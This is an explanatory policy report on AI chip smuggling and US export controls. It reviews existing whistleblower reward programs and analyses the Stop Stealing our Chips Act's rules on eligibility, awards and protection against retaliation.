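# Whistleblower rewards for reporting export control violations and AI chip smuggling

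## How chip export rules are broken and why enforcement depends on information

A whistleblower reward program pays people who report lawbreaking a share of the money the government then collects from the offender. US financial regulators have run such programs for more than a decade. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to create one for export controls, the rules on which goods may leave the United States and who may receive them. Their main concern is the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. Their main bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May 2026. The case for paying tipsters depends on how chips reach buyers who are barred from having them, and on how little the government can see of that process.

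### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA also covers items that have already left the United States, whether they are shipped between foreign countries or transferred within one, so a company in Singapore can break US law by sending a controlled server on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, notes that the rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with US inputs and technology.

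BIS first controlled advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, put the possible volume at up to one million chips. By late November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of about 880,000, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

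Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remain off limits to China. It is also illegal to ship an H200 there without a license, or to anyone other than the licensed buyer. H200 violations are hard to report because a warehouse worker who sees a crate of the chips leave for Shenzhen cannot tell from the crate whether the shipment is legal.

### From the chipmaker to the data center

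An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the die, the piece of silicon at its core. A server builder such as Dell, Supermicro or Asus mounts several chips in a server. The builder sells servers directly to a data center operator or to a distributor, which may sell them to a reseller, often in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia. Freight forwarders ship the servers between these companies and arrange the customs papers. The data center operator installs the servers and either uses them or rents out their computing power.

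Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted, and recent cases involve diversion at nearly every step. Some allegedly began with a lie to the seller. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Singapore prosecutors accuse executives of the Aperia group of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought.

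In a larger case involving Supermicro, US prosecutors allege that employees steered $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China. In a separate Texas case, the smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with the name of a company that did not exist.

Chips can also go missing at their final destination. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both figures come from Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's survey of smuggling cases, *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference of about 50,000 is a reason for suspicion but does not prove where the chips went.

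Under US law, liability extends beyond the exporter to anyone who buys, stores, transports, finances or forwards an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A forwarder who knows the declared destination is false is therefore both an offender and a potential witness.

### Why the trail goes cold

An exporter can ask its first customer who the end user will be and screen the names it receives, but after the sale it mostly has to rely on what that customer says. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) argues that AI chip controls are hard to enforce mainly because neither BIS nor the exporting companies fully know where chips end up or who owns them. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, but officials describe the same difficulty. Peters (2026), the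 head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators use increasingly complex international networks to hide what they do and that the bureau's resources have not kept pace.

BIS may inspect goods after delivery, but abroad it depends on the host government, which can itself investigate only within its own borders. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes false declarations under its own law. When its police began tracing suspect servers in 2025, they could follow them only as far as Malaysia and had to ask Malaysia and the United States for further information. Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that Singapore had also asked for information on Supermicro in 2025 and had received little by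 November 2026.

Technology may close part of this gap. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to run a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. This would help most with operators who intend to comply, and less with servers that never reach the data center named on the order.

### Two facts that came from outside

In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by Huawei, the company at the center of China's effort to replace Nvidia, and found that the die inside appeared to have been made by TSMC. US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC reported this to US authorities only after TechInsights told it about the finding. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, Huawei had by then used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies, enough for over a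 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators.

The alleged deception in this case was about who had placed the order, not a false label on a shipment, and neither TSMC's compliance staff nor BIS caught it during production. A teardown is a slow way to detect this kind of deception because it can't happen until the finished product is in circulation. People at the front companies could have exposed the arrangement much earlier if any of them had wanted to.

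The second case began early in 2025, when the Singapore authorities received an anonymous tip about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that companies were shipping to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Police raided the companies on February 26 and charged three men the next day. At a media conference on March 3, K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the tip had not come from any government and the United States had made no request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). He said the servers had gone from Dell and Supermicro to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

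Ten days later, prosecutors told a court that the transactions totaled $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). About $250 million of that related to two of the men and $140 million to the third, Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reported. By November 13, 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and the newest defendant's two firms had allegedly bought 917 of the servers in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

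Nobody has said publicly who sent this tip, and a competitor or a disappointed customer could have known enough to write it. IAPS therefore reads too much into the tip by citing it as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. The case does show that one private person's report could open an investigation into hundreds of millions of dollars of trade that no government had flagged to Singapore. Because it is a fraud case under Singapore law, it does not in itself produce a US penalty from which BIS could pay a reward.

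Some investigations begin without a tip. According to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the Megaspeed inquiry began with Commerce's own monitoring, which picked up suspicious activity in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company's premises and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore found too little evidence to charge Huang, in part because it had received limited information. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Although monitoring identified the company, the effort to establish what happened to its chips has taken more than two years so far, and the criminal investigation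 is still open.

### How many chips have reached China

The research group Epoch AI published the best current estimate of AI computing power smuggled into China on April 29, 2026. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts one newer chip as more than one of Nvidia's older H100s. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, or about 466,000 physical chips. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centers abroad.

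Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach the published figure. For the first, it added up the diversion cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the sum for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate was based on sellers inside China, where selling these chips is not a crime and brokers advertise fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the brokers, which gave 700,000.

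An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI modeled its resale method on CNAS's and both draw on much of the same journalism.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip diversion has two weaknesses. First, the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations make up almost nine-tenths of the known cases by computing power, and no court has yet ruled on either. The second and larger weakness is that nobody has measured how much chip diversion gets detected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent has come to light, with a middle guess of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the width of the estimate's interval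 comes from this uncertainty about detection.

### What a violation can cost

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA lets the Commerce Department impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Inflation adjustments raised the fixed sum to $374,474 in 2025, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). That amount still applies because the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment. The formula requires the October price index, which was unavailable because of the autumn 2025 government shutdown, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained in *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

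For AI chips the fixed sum hardly matters, because twice the transaction's value exceeds it once a sale passes about $187,000. Eight H100s at roughly $25,000 each cost $200,000. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a blacklisted company. Peters called this a statutory maximum, which implies underlying sales of about $126 million. He nonetheless told Congress that ECRA's penalties are too low to deter violations. A bill introduced in June 2026 would raise the ceiling to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) listed it as still in committee.

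BIS can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting. Criminal penalties include fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A person convicted of violating the controls must also forfeit property used in the violation and the proceeds from it. Forfeiture is legally separate from a fine, which matters if a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of "the penalty."

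A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The civil provision has no such general requirement, but Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew of the violation. A tip is therefore more useful if it includes evidence of what the seller knew. Customs data may show that a server went to the wrong place, but they seldom show what the seller knew when it shipped the server. Emails, chat messages and verbal instructions can show this, and the people who have that evidence mostly work for the companies involved or trade with them.

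### What a reward program is

In a reward program, the agency investigates a tip itself and pays the tipster a share of any penalty it collects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays 10 to 30 percent. A tip line takes reports but pays nothing. That may be enough for someone with a grudge or a strong conscience, but it gives a sales manager whose bonus depends on the deal little reason to report it.

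Laws against retaliation forbid employers to fire or demote workers for reporting violations. These laws limit what workers can lose but, unlike a reward, offer them no benefit for reporting. They also don't help independent brokers, who have no employer to sue.

Qui tam is the mechanism most similar to a reward program, and people often confuse the two. In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person sues the violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the recovery. The False Claims Act of 1863, which targets fraud against the government, allows these suits, and Grunewald reports that they brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under it in 2022. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled the arrangement unconstitutional, and the government appealed. A reward program avoids that dispute because the government brings every case. But tipsters have less control, because they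 must wait for the agency to act, whereas a qui tam plaintiff can usually continue a case that the government declines to join.

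## Which existing programs already pay for export control tips

No federal program pays people specifically for reporting export control violations. Someone who reports chip smuggling today can earn a reward only if the scheme also breaks another law, such as a sanctions order or the rules on what listed companies tell their shareholders. BIS takes tips but does not pay for them. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, BIS has instead encouraged whistleblowers to report export violations to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. FinCEN runs the closest existing equivalent to the program the bill would create.

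### FinCEN's program for money laundering and sanctions

Congress created FinCEN's program in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. At first the program covered only violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks and other financial firms to keep records, report certain transactions and guard against money laundering. A tipster could receive up to 30 percent of what the government collected, but the law set no minimum share, and awards depended on Congress appropriating the money.

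A second law fixed both problems in December 2022. It guaranteed eligible tipsters at least 10 percent and set up the Financial Integrity Fund, which takes in penalties from successful cases and can pay awards without a further appropriation. Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) puts the size of the revolving fund at $300 million. The 2022 law also extended the program to three statutes that underlie US sanctions. The most important for exports is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the president to restrict dealings with foreign countries, companies and individuals after declaring a national emergency. The other two are the Trading With the Enemy Act and the Kingpin Act, which targets drug traffickers.

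A tip earns money only if it leads to a "covered action." FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), the proposed regulation for the program, defines this as a case that the Treasury or the Justice Department brings under one of the four statutes, or for a conspiracy to violate one, and that ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. ECRA is not among the four, so a prosecution under ECRA alone does not count, however large the fine. Adding a charge of money laundering, which is in a different title of the U.S. Code from the Bank Secrecy Act, does not make the tipster in a smuggling case eligible either.

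Export cases used to fit the program better because the government brought some of them under IEEPA before ECRA passed, as a law firm that supports the bill notes in whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That does little to help with AI chip cases, because BIS did not control the chips as a class until four years after ECRA passed.

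An export case can still qualify if it overlaps with sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions against listed people and companies and against countries such as Iran, and some of those sanctions also apply to foreign companies that re-export US goods. But the United States has no general embargo on China, and the trade blacklist that Commerce put Megaspeed on is separate from OFAC's list. Export rules can therefore bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to a Chinese data center operator that isn't under OFAC sanctions.

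The size of a reward can also depend on which charges a prosecutor chooses, and the tipster has no say in that choice and cannot appeal it. FinCEN proposes to count all the money in a covered action, even the part that relates to other laws. In its example, the Justice Department brings one charge under the Bank Secrecy Act and another for bank fraud, and the fines for both count toward the reward. By the same logic, a single sanctions charge in a chip smuggling indictment would make the ECRA fine count too.

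### When a penalty from BIS counts

A BIS penalty alone does not qualify a whistleblower for a reward, because BIS is part of the Commerce Department, not the Treasury or the Justice Department, and because it imposes its fines under ECRA. IAPS stresses the first reason, but the second matters as much, since it also excludes criminal cases that the Justice Department brings under ECRA.

A BIS penalty can count as a "related action," a successful case that another agency brings based on the same tip. FinCEN names BIS as an agency that might bring one. But a related action requires a covered action first, and a BIS fine does not count toward the covered action's $1 million threshold.

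This means that a small change in the amount OFAC collects can eliminate a large award. If a tip led OFAC to collect $2 million from a trading company for a sanctions violation and BIS to collect $100 million for the exports involved, the tipster would receive 10 to 30 percent of the combined $102 million, or $10.2 million to $30.6 million. If OFAC collected only $900,000, the tipster would receive nothing, even though the tip would still have led to BIS's $100 million.

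FinCEN also leaves out forfeited property, frozen assets and compensation for victims. Excluding forfeiture matters for smuggling because a convicted smuggler could in some cases forfeit proceeds worth more than the fine.

### Five years without a payout

FinCEN received 12 new tips in 2021 and 143 in 2023. It estimates a total of 465 for 2021 through 2025, including a projection for most of 2025, but counted only 12 award applications over the same five years. About a fifth of the early tips also went to other agencies' programs. FinCEN does not say how many tips concerned exports.

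None of these applicants appears to have received any money. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, noted in early 2026 that there were no reported payouts. FinCEN explains on its *Whistleblower Program* page that it will begin to process and pay awards only when its regulation is final. It published the proposed version on April 1, 2026, more than five years after the first law, and gave the public 60 days to comment. It does not appear to have issued a final version by late November. In September, FinCEN was still advertising "possible awards" in a bulletin on Iranian finance that Newsroom America listed.

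Under the proposed rule, people who have already sent FinCEN a tip would not need to resend it, but those who have already applied for an award would have to reapply. FinCEN would presume that a tipster should get the full 30 percent of the money collected if that comes to $15 million or less, which covers cases with collections of up to $50 million.

FinCEN shares tips with the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, whose prosecutors handle export cases. Someone who reports chip smuggling to FinCEN can therefore help win a conviction under ECRA and still have no claim to a reward.

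### The Justice Department's own programs

In August 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division launched a pilot program that pays for tips about corporate crime. It first covered offenses by financial institutions, foreign and domestic bribery, and certain health care fraud. In May 2025 the division added subjects including sanctions offenses, fraud in federal contracting, immigration violations, and "trade, tariff, and customs fraud."

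The Justice Department's pilot pays awards only from forfeited money, which FinCEN's program excludes. If the net proceeds forfeited exceed $1 million, the tipster can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. Even then, the department can decide not to pay.

Export control offenses are not on the pilot's list. A tipster's lawyer could argue that a false export declaration is a kind of customs fraud, but the argument is weak because the department grouped customs fraud with tariff evasion, which concerns imports. The department also could have named export controls next to sanctions if it had meant to include them, as it does in its policy on companies that report themselves. The forfeited proceeds of an ordinary chip smuggling case therefore probably fall outside both the pilot and FinCEN's program.

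Under that policy, the department's National Security Division will generally not prosecute or fine a company that voluntarily discloses its own export crimes, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. The department offers no money to an employee who reports the company. Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* describes rewards for individuals and leniency for companies as parts of one strategy to bring the government more information. But the two can conflict, because if a company confesses first, there may be no fine from which to pay a reward.

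FinCEN's proposed rule would make this more likely in sanctions cases. Compliance officers and auditors would have to wait 120 days after learning of a violation before reporting it to FinCEN, or lose their eligibility for an award. FinCEN wants to give companies time to investigate and, if they choose, to disclose the violation themselves. Compliance officers and auditors are among the people most likely to notice that an end user does not exist.

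On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department announced its newest program, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (Justice Department, 2026; Viviani, 2026). It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. The payment comes when prosecutors file the charges, while most reward programs pay only after a case has ended and the government has its money. The tipster can still seek a larger award elsewhere if the case later produces a big penalty.

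Such a payment would suit chip smuggling well, because prosecutors can charge a broker in Malaysia long before they can arrest him or collect anything from him, if they ever can. But according to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page, the program doesn't cover export offenses. It covers only health care offenses and fraud on programs or benefits, such as food stamps, student aid and unemployment insurance, run by eight federal departments and agencies. It also excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud.

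### Suing under the False Claims Act

A qui tam lawsuit under the False Claims Act has no minimum penalty, and no agency has to act before the tipster can sue. The tipster receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. These suits have produced billions of dollars, so this route has one of the best records of paying.

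The act is hard to use against smugglers because the government must have lost money. It applies to people who obtain federal funds by fraud or evade a debt to the government, and a reseller that sends servers to Shenzhen has usually done neither. A federal appeals court held in 2016, in a case against DuPont, that a regulatory penalty the government has not yet imposed is not a debt of this kind, so a smuggler's potential fine does not count.

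One exception is a server builder that falsely certifies that it obeys export law to win a federal contract. An employee who could prove this might have a case, but would also have to show that the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. Such a case could not be brought against a reseller abroad with no federal customers.

The act also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024, a judge in Florida ruled against qui tam in the case of Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused medical companies of defrauding Medicare. The judge reasoned that a private plaintiff who sues for the United States acts as a federal officer, and nobody had appointed Zafirov as the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed this decision on September 1, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court?* (2026), the court held that such plaintiffs are not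 officers because they do not occupy "continuing positions."

The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which still has to consider whether qui tam suits give private people power that belongs to the executive branch and whether they get around the president's duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. Holland & Knight (2026) expects little immediate change because four other federal appeals courts have also upheld these suits. The defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defendants in two other health care cases, Penelow and Taylor, have raised similar objections, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

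For chip smuggling, the outcome matters mainly if Congress allows qui tam suits for export violations, because a new qui tam law would face the same objections as the old one. Grunewald raises such suits as a possible addition to a reward program.

### When a listed company misleads its investors

The SEC pays its 10 to 30 percent only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. It has paid more than $2.2 billion since the program began, though it denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

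An illegal export does not itself violate securities law, but a company whose shares trade in the United States can violate that law by misleading investors about the export. For example, a listed server builder might earn a tenth of its revenue from customers it knows to be fronts for Chinese buyers while assuring shareholders that it complies with export rules. An employee with emails proving this could report the false statement to the SEC. The reward would depend on what the SEC collected for the false statement and would not count any separate BIS fine for the exports.

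The statement has to be false and matter to a reasonable investor, so a few diverted servers would seldom be enough at a company of Nvidia's size. This route is realistic for large schemes at Dell, Supermicro or another listed seller. Most people at small resellers and freight forwarders can't use it, because their employers have no public shareholders to mislead.

Investors can also profit from such information without a reward program. Grunewald cites a Hindenburg Research report alleging that Supermicro products had reached a Russian distributor despite sanctions. Hindenburg was a short seller, a firm that profits when a company's share price falls. Short selling, too, is possible only if the company has tradable shares.

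Two other programs are even less likely to apply. The Internal Revenue Service pays for tips about unpaid US taxes, which could include a tip about an American smuggler who hides his profits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) pays for tips about commodities and derivatives markets, which have little to do with servers.

### A warehouse manager's tip

Suppose a private reseller in Malaysia buys $20 million of servers with Nvidia chips that can't legally be exported to China. It declares a Malaysian data center as the end user. Workers at its warehouse relabel the crates and send them to Shenzhen. The Chinese buyer is not under US sanctions and pays in yuan through a bank in Hong Kong, so no money passes through a US bank. The warehouse manager photographs the old and new labels and sends the pictures and the shipping records to the US government.

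BIS could fine the reseller up to $40 million, twice the value of the sale, and prosecutors could charge its owners under ECRA. The manager's chances of a reward would be as follows.

| Route | Would it pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | No | It can fine the reseller but has no reward program |
| FinCEN | No | The scheme broke neither sanctions nor the Bank Secrecy Act, so the BIS fine has no covered action to attach to |
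| Justice Department pilot (2024) | Almost certainly not | Export control offenses are not on its list |
| Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (2026) | No | It covers health care and federal program fraud |
| False Claims Act | No | The reseller took no federal money and owed the government no debt |
| SEC | No | The reseller has no public shareholders |

If the servers instead went on from Shenzhen to a buyer in Iran, OFAC could act against the reseller under IEEPA. If OFAC collected $5 million and BIS collected its $40 million, thirty percent of the $45 million total would be $13.5 million. That is below FinCEN's $15 million threshold, so the manager could expect the full amount once the rule was final. The photographs would be the same in both cases, and the manager might not know which case he was in, because his warehouse's shipping records would end at Shenzhen.

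If a payment was made in dollars through New York, a US bank that ignored clear warning signs about it might violate the Bank Secrecy Act, and a penalty of more than $1 million against the bank could be a covered action. But his tip would have to lead to the case against the bank, and pictures of labels don't show what its staff knew.

Even if the manager told the workers to change the labels, he could still claim an award from FinCEN in the Iranian case, provided that no court convicted him of a related crime. FinCEN could reduce his award for his involvement, and it would leave out of the calculation any penalty that resulted substantially from conduct he had directed. It offers no immunity, so his tip would give US prosecutors evidence against him.

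## What the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would do

Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, the US government could pay the Malaysian warehouse manager even if none of the servers went on to Iran. The bill would add a reward program to ECRA, so a fine for breaking the export rules would be enough for a reward. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would run the program and could pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the collected penalty.

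The U.S. Senate passed its version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on May 20, 2026, and that version has advanced the furthest. It differs from the House versions on several points that affect tipsters, including whether Commerce has to pay them.

### Who could claim a reward

The Senate text defines a whistleblower as any individual who gives Commerce information about a possible violation of the export rules. The definition expressly includes people who are not US citizens, and two or more people can report together. Companies cannot claim rewards, so TechInsights, which found the TSMC die inside Huawei's processor, would not have been eligible, although one of its analysts might have been.

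Federal employees cannot claim awards for reports they make as part of their duties. The bill also excludes individuals on three lists: OFAC's sanctions list, the Denied Persons List of people whom BIS has barred from exporting, and the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist. The exclusion covers only people named on a list, so an unlisted accountant at a blacklisted company could still claim an award.

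The manager's information would also have to be original, meaning that it comes from his own knowledge or analysis and that Commerce does not know it from any other source. He could not just pass on allegations from a court case, a government report or the press, unless he was the source of them. He would also have to come forward before any government official asks him for the information. This could exclude a witness whom the Singapore police had already questioned, because the text does not limit "government official" to American officials.

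Because original information can include analysis, outsiders could qualify for a reward. A researcher might compare a cloud company's import records with the size of its data centers and work out that thousands of chips were missing. But she would have to tell the government something it didn't already know. The Commerce Department was already suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, so a tip in 2025 that the company's purchases looked odd would probably have added nothing. An employee who knew where the missing chips had gone could still have had original information.

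### From the first report to an award

Commerce would have 120 days after the bill became law to start the program and provide a secure online portal for reports. Whistleblowers could use the portal to report a company, or a shipment that had left, was leaving or was about to leave.

He could also report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, although Commerce may require his name before it pays him. The SEC, by contrast, requires anonymous tipsters who want an award to have a lawyer.

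To qualify for an award, the manager must submit his information under penalty of perjury, so he could be prosecuted for lying in it. The text does not explain how someone can swear to a statement without revealing his name. The SEC solves this by having the tipster sign a declaration that his lawyer keeps. An unsworn anonymous note would earn nothing unless the sender later submitted the same facts under oath and Commerce accepted them as the basis for an award.

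Within 60 days of receiving a report, Commerce must decide whether it is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It must pursue the investigation "with urgency" and finish in a "reasonable amount of time." The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), set a limit of 180 days except in particularly complex cases. The investigation of Megaspeed has already taken more than two years, so many of the cases the sponsors care about most would probably have needed that exception.

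Commerce must update the tipster within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. The updates could contain very little, because Commerce may leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether one exists. The bill sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Commerce can bar a person from sending more reports if it has found several of their earlier ones not credible.

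Under the Senate text, Commerce "may" reward a tipster but does not have to, even if the tip leads to a large fine. If it pays, the total must be at least 10 percent of the collected penalty, so the tipster would receive either a substantial sum or nothing. The text provides no appeal against a refusal, and ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review, so a rejected tipster would probably have little recourse.

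### Compliance officers and auditors

Companies employ compliance officers and auditors to find violations so that the companies can correct them. If these employees could earn millions by going straight to the government, they would have less reason to raise problems internally. The Senate text therefore bars awards for information that people get through certain roles:

- officers, directors, trustees and partners of an entity that handles a company's internal processes for legal violations
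- employees of an entity that conducts compliance work or internal audits for the company
- employees of public accounting firms, for some work that federal securities law requires

This wording resembles the SEC's rule but is less clear. The SEC's rule covers employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, as well as people at outside firms that do such work. The Senate text mentions only employees of "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for the person." Either reading of "entity" would lead to a result the sponsors probably did not intend. If it means an outside firm, the bar would not apply to a reseller's own compliance officer. If it includes the reseller itself, the bar could extend to anyone there who learned of the smuggling through work, including the warehouse manager.

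People in these roles can still receive an award in three situations. The first is when they reasonably believe reporting is necessary to stop conduct "likely to cause significant financial harm." This exception fits securities fraud, in which investors lose money, better than chip smuggling, which mainly harms national security and profits the seller. A compliance officer might have to argue that the conduct exposed the employer to a ruinous fine.

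They can also claim if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by shredding shipping records that BIS has requested.

Otherwise they must report the problem to the company's audit committee, its head of legal affairs or compliance, or their own supervisor, and then wait 120 days, the same period that FinCEN proposes. At a dishonest reseller, the supervisor may be running the scheme, and the wait would give him time to destroy evidence.

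If the company discloses the violation first, the compliance officer could lose the award, because Commerce would then have the information from another source. The House versions avoid this by counting the information as original if the whistleblower was its original source, but the Senate text has no such exception.

### Tipsters who took part in the smuggling

The Senate text does not expressly exclude people who took part in the violation. The warehouse manager could apply for a share of the reseller's fine even if he had planned the whole scheme and been convicted.

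The SEC's program is stricter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created it, forbids awards to anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. When the SEC calculates an award, it excludes any penalty the tipster must pay, and any his company must pay mainly because of conduct he directed, planned or initiated. It can reduce the award further if the tipster shares the blame.

Commerce would have other ways to deny the manager an award. It could simply decide not to pay him, or argue that he got his information by "means that violates Federal or State criminal law." That is a separate ground for disqualification, though it seems aimed at stolen documents. If BIS put him on the Denied Persons List after his conviction, that might also exclude him.

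Commerce could not, however, reduce his award to a token sum. It must set the amount according to the information's accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness. These criteria do not include guilt, and the minimum still applies. If the reseller paid a $40 million fine, a guilty manager would get either at least $4 million or nothing.

Rewarding some participants makes sense, because the broker who arranged an illegal shipment often knows the most about it. Paying the person who planned the crime is much harder to defend, and Congress could prohibit it by copying the SEC's limits. None of the bill's versions offers immunity, so participants would still risk prosecution by coming forward.

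### Protection against retaliation

The Senate text forbids employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower for lawful acts such as reporting to Commerce or testifying. Anyone who knowingly reports false information loses this protection.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue directly in federal district court. If she wins, the employer must give her the job back with the seniority she would have had, pay her twice her lost wages with interest, and cover her legal costs. A sales manager who earned $150,000 a year and spent two years out of work would receive $600,000 plus interest. An employee cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned or should have learned the important facts, and no suit can begin after ten years. These terms closely follow Dodd-Frank.

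The Act would ban retaliation only against a "whistleblower," which it defines as someone who provides information to the Secretary of Commerce. An employee who has told only her boss may therefore not be protected, even though the text forbids retaliation for "reporting violations to the employer."

The Supreme Court considered very similar wording in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* in 2018. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. The court ruled unanimously that the law's ban on retaliation did not protect him.

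An employee who reports only to her employer would almost certainly have no protection under the Senate text. One could argue that the text's words about reporting to an employer would then be pointless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, and its reasoning also fits the Senate text. Such words still help an employee who reports to both the agency and her employer and is fired for the internal report.

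The House versions solve this problem by protecting people who report internally, whether or not they have gone to Commerce. They also forbid employers to impede anyone from contacting Commerce, which could apply to a confidentiality agreement that prohibits such contact. But only people who are fired or otherwise discriminated against can sue, so the government would have to enforce the ban in other cases.

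Compliance officers are in the worst position under the Senate text. To qualify for an award, an officer may have to report to the company and wait 120 days, and the company could fire her during that time without violating the bill. She could protect herself by reporting to Commerce on the same day she reports to the company, but this might disqualify her from the award. The text is unclear about whether the 120 days must pass before she contacts Commerce or only before Commerce pays her.

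### Who could learn the tipster's name

Commerce must not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a tipster's identity, and nobody can obtain it through a Freedom of Information Act request. But if the government brings a public case, it may have to give the information to the defendant. The attorney general can also present it to a grand jury and share it with potential witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation. Leaving out the manager's name might not be enough to protect him, because his employer could work out who had been able to photograph the labels.

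Commerce can share the information with other US agencies when it considers this necessary for export enforcement, and those agencies must keep it confidential on the same terms. Commerce can also share it with foreign law enforcement, subject to whatever confidentiality assurances the commerce secretary considers appropriate. The text does not require the tipster's consent or limit sharing to allied countries.

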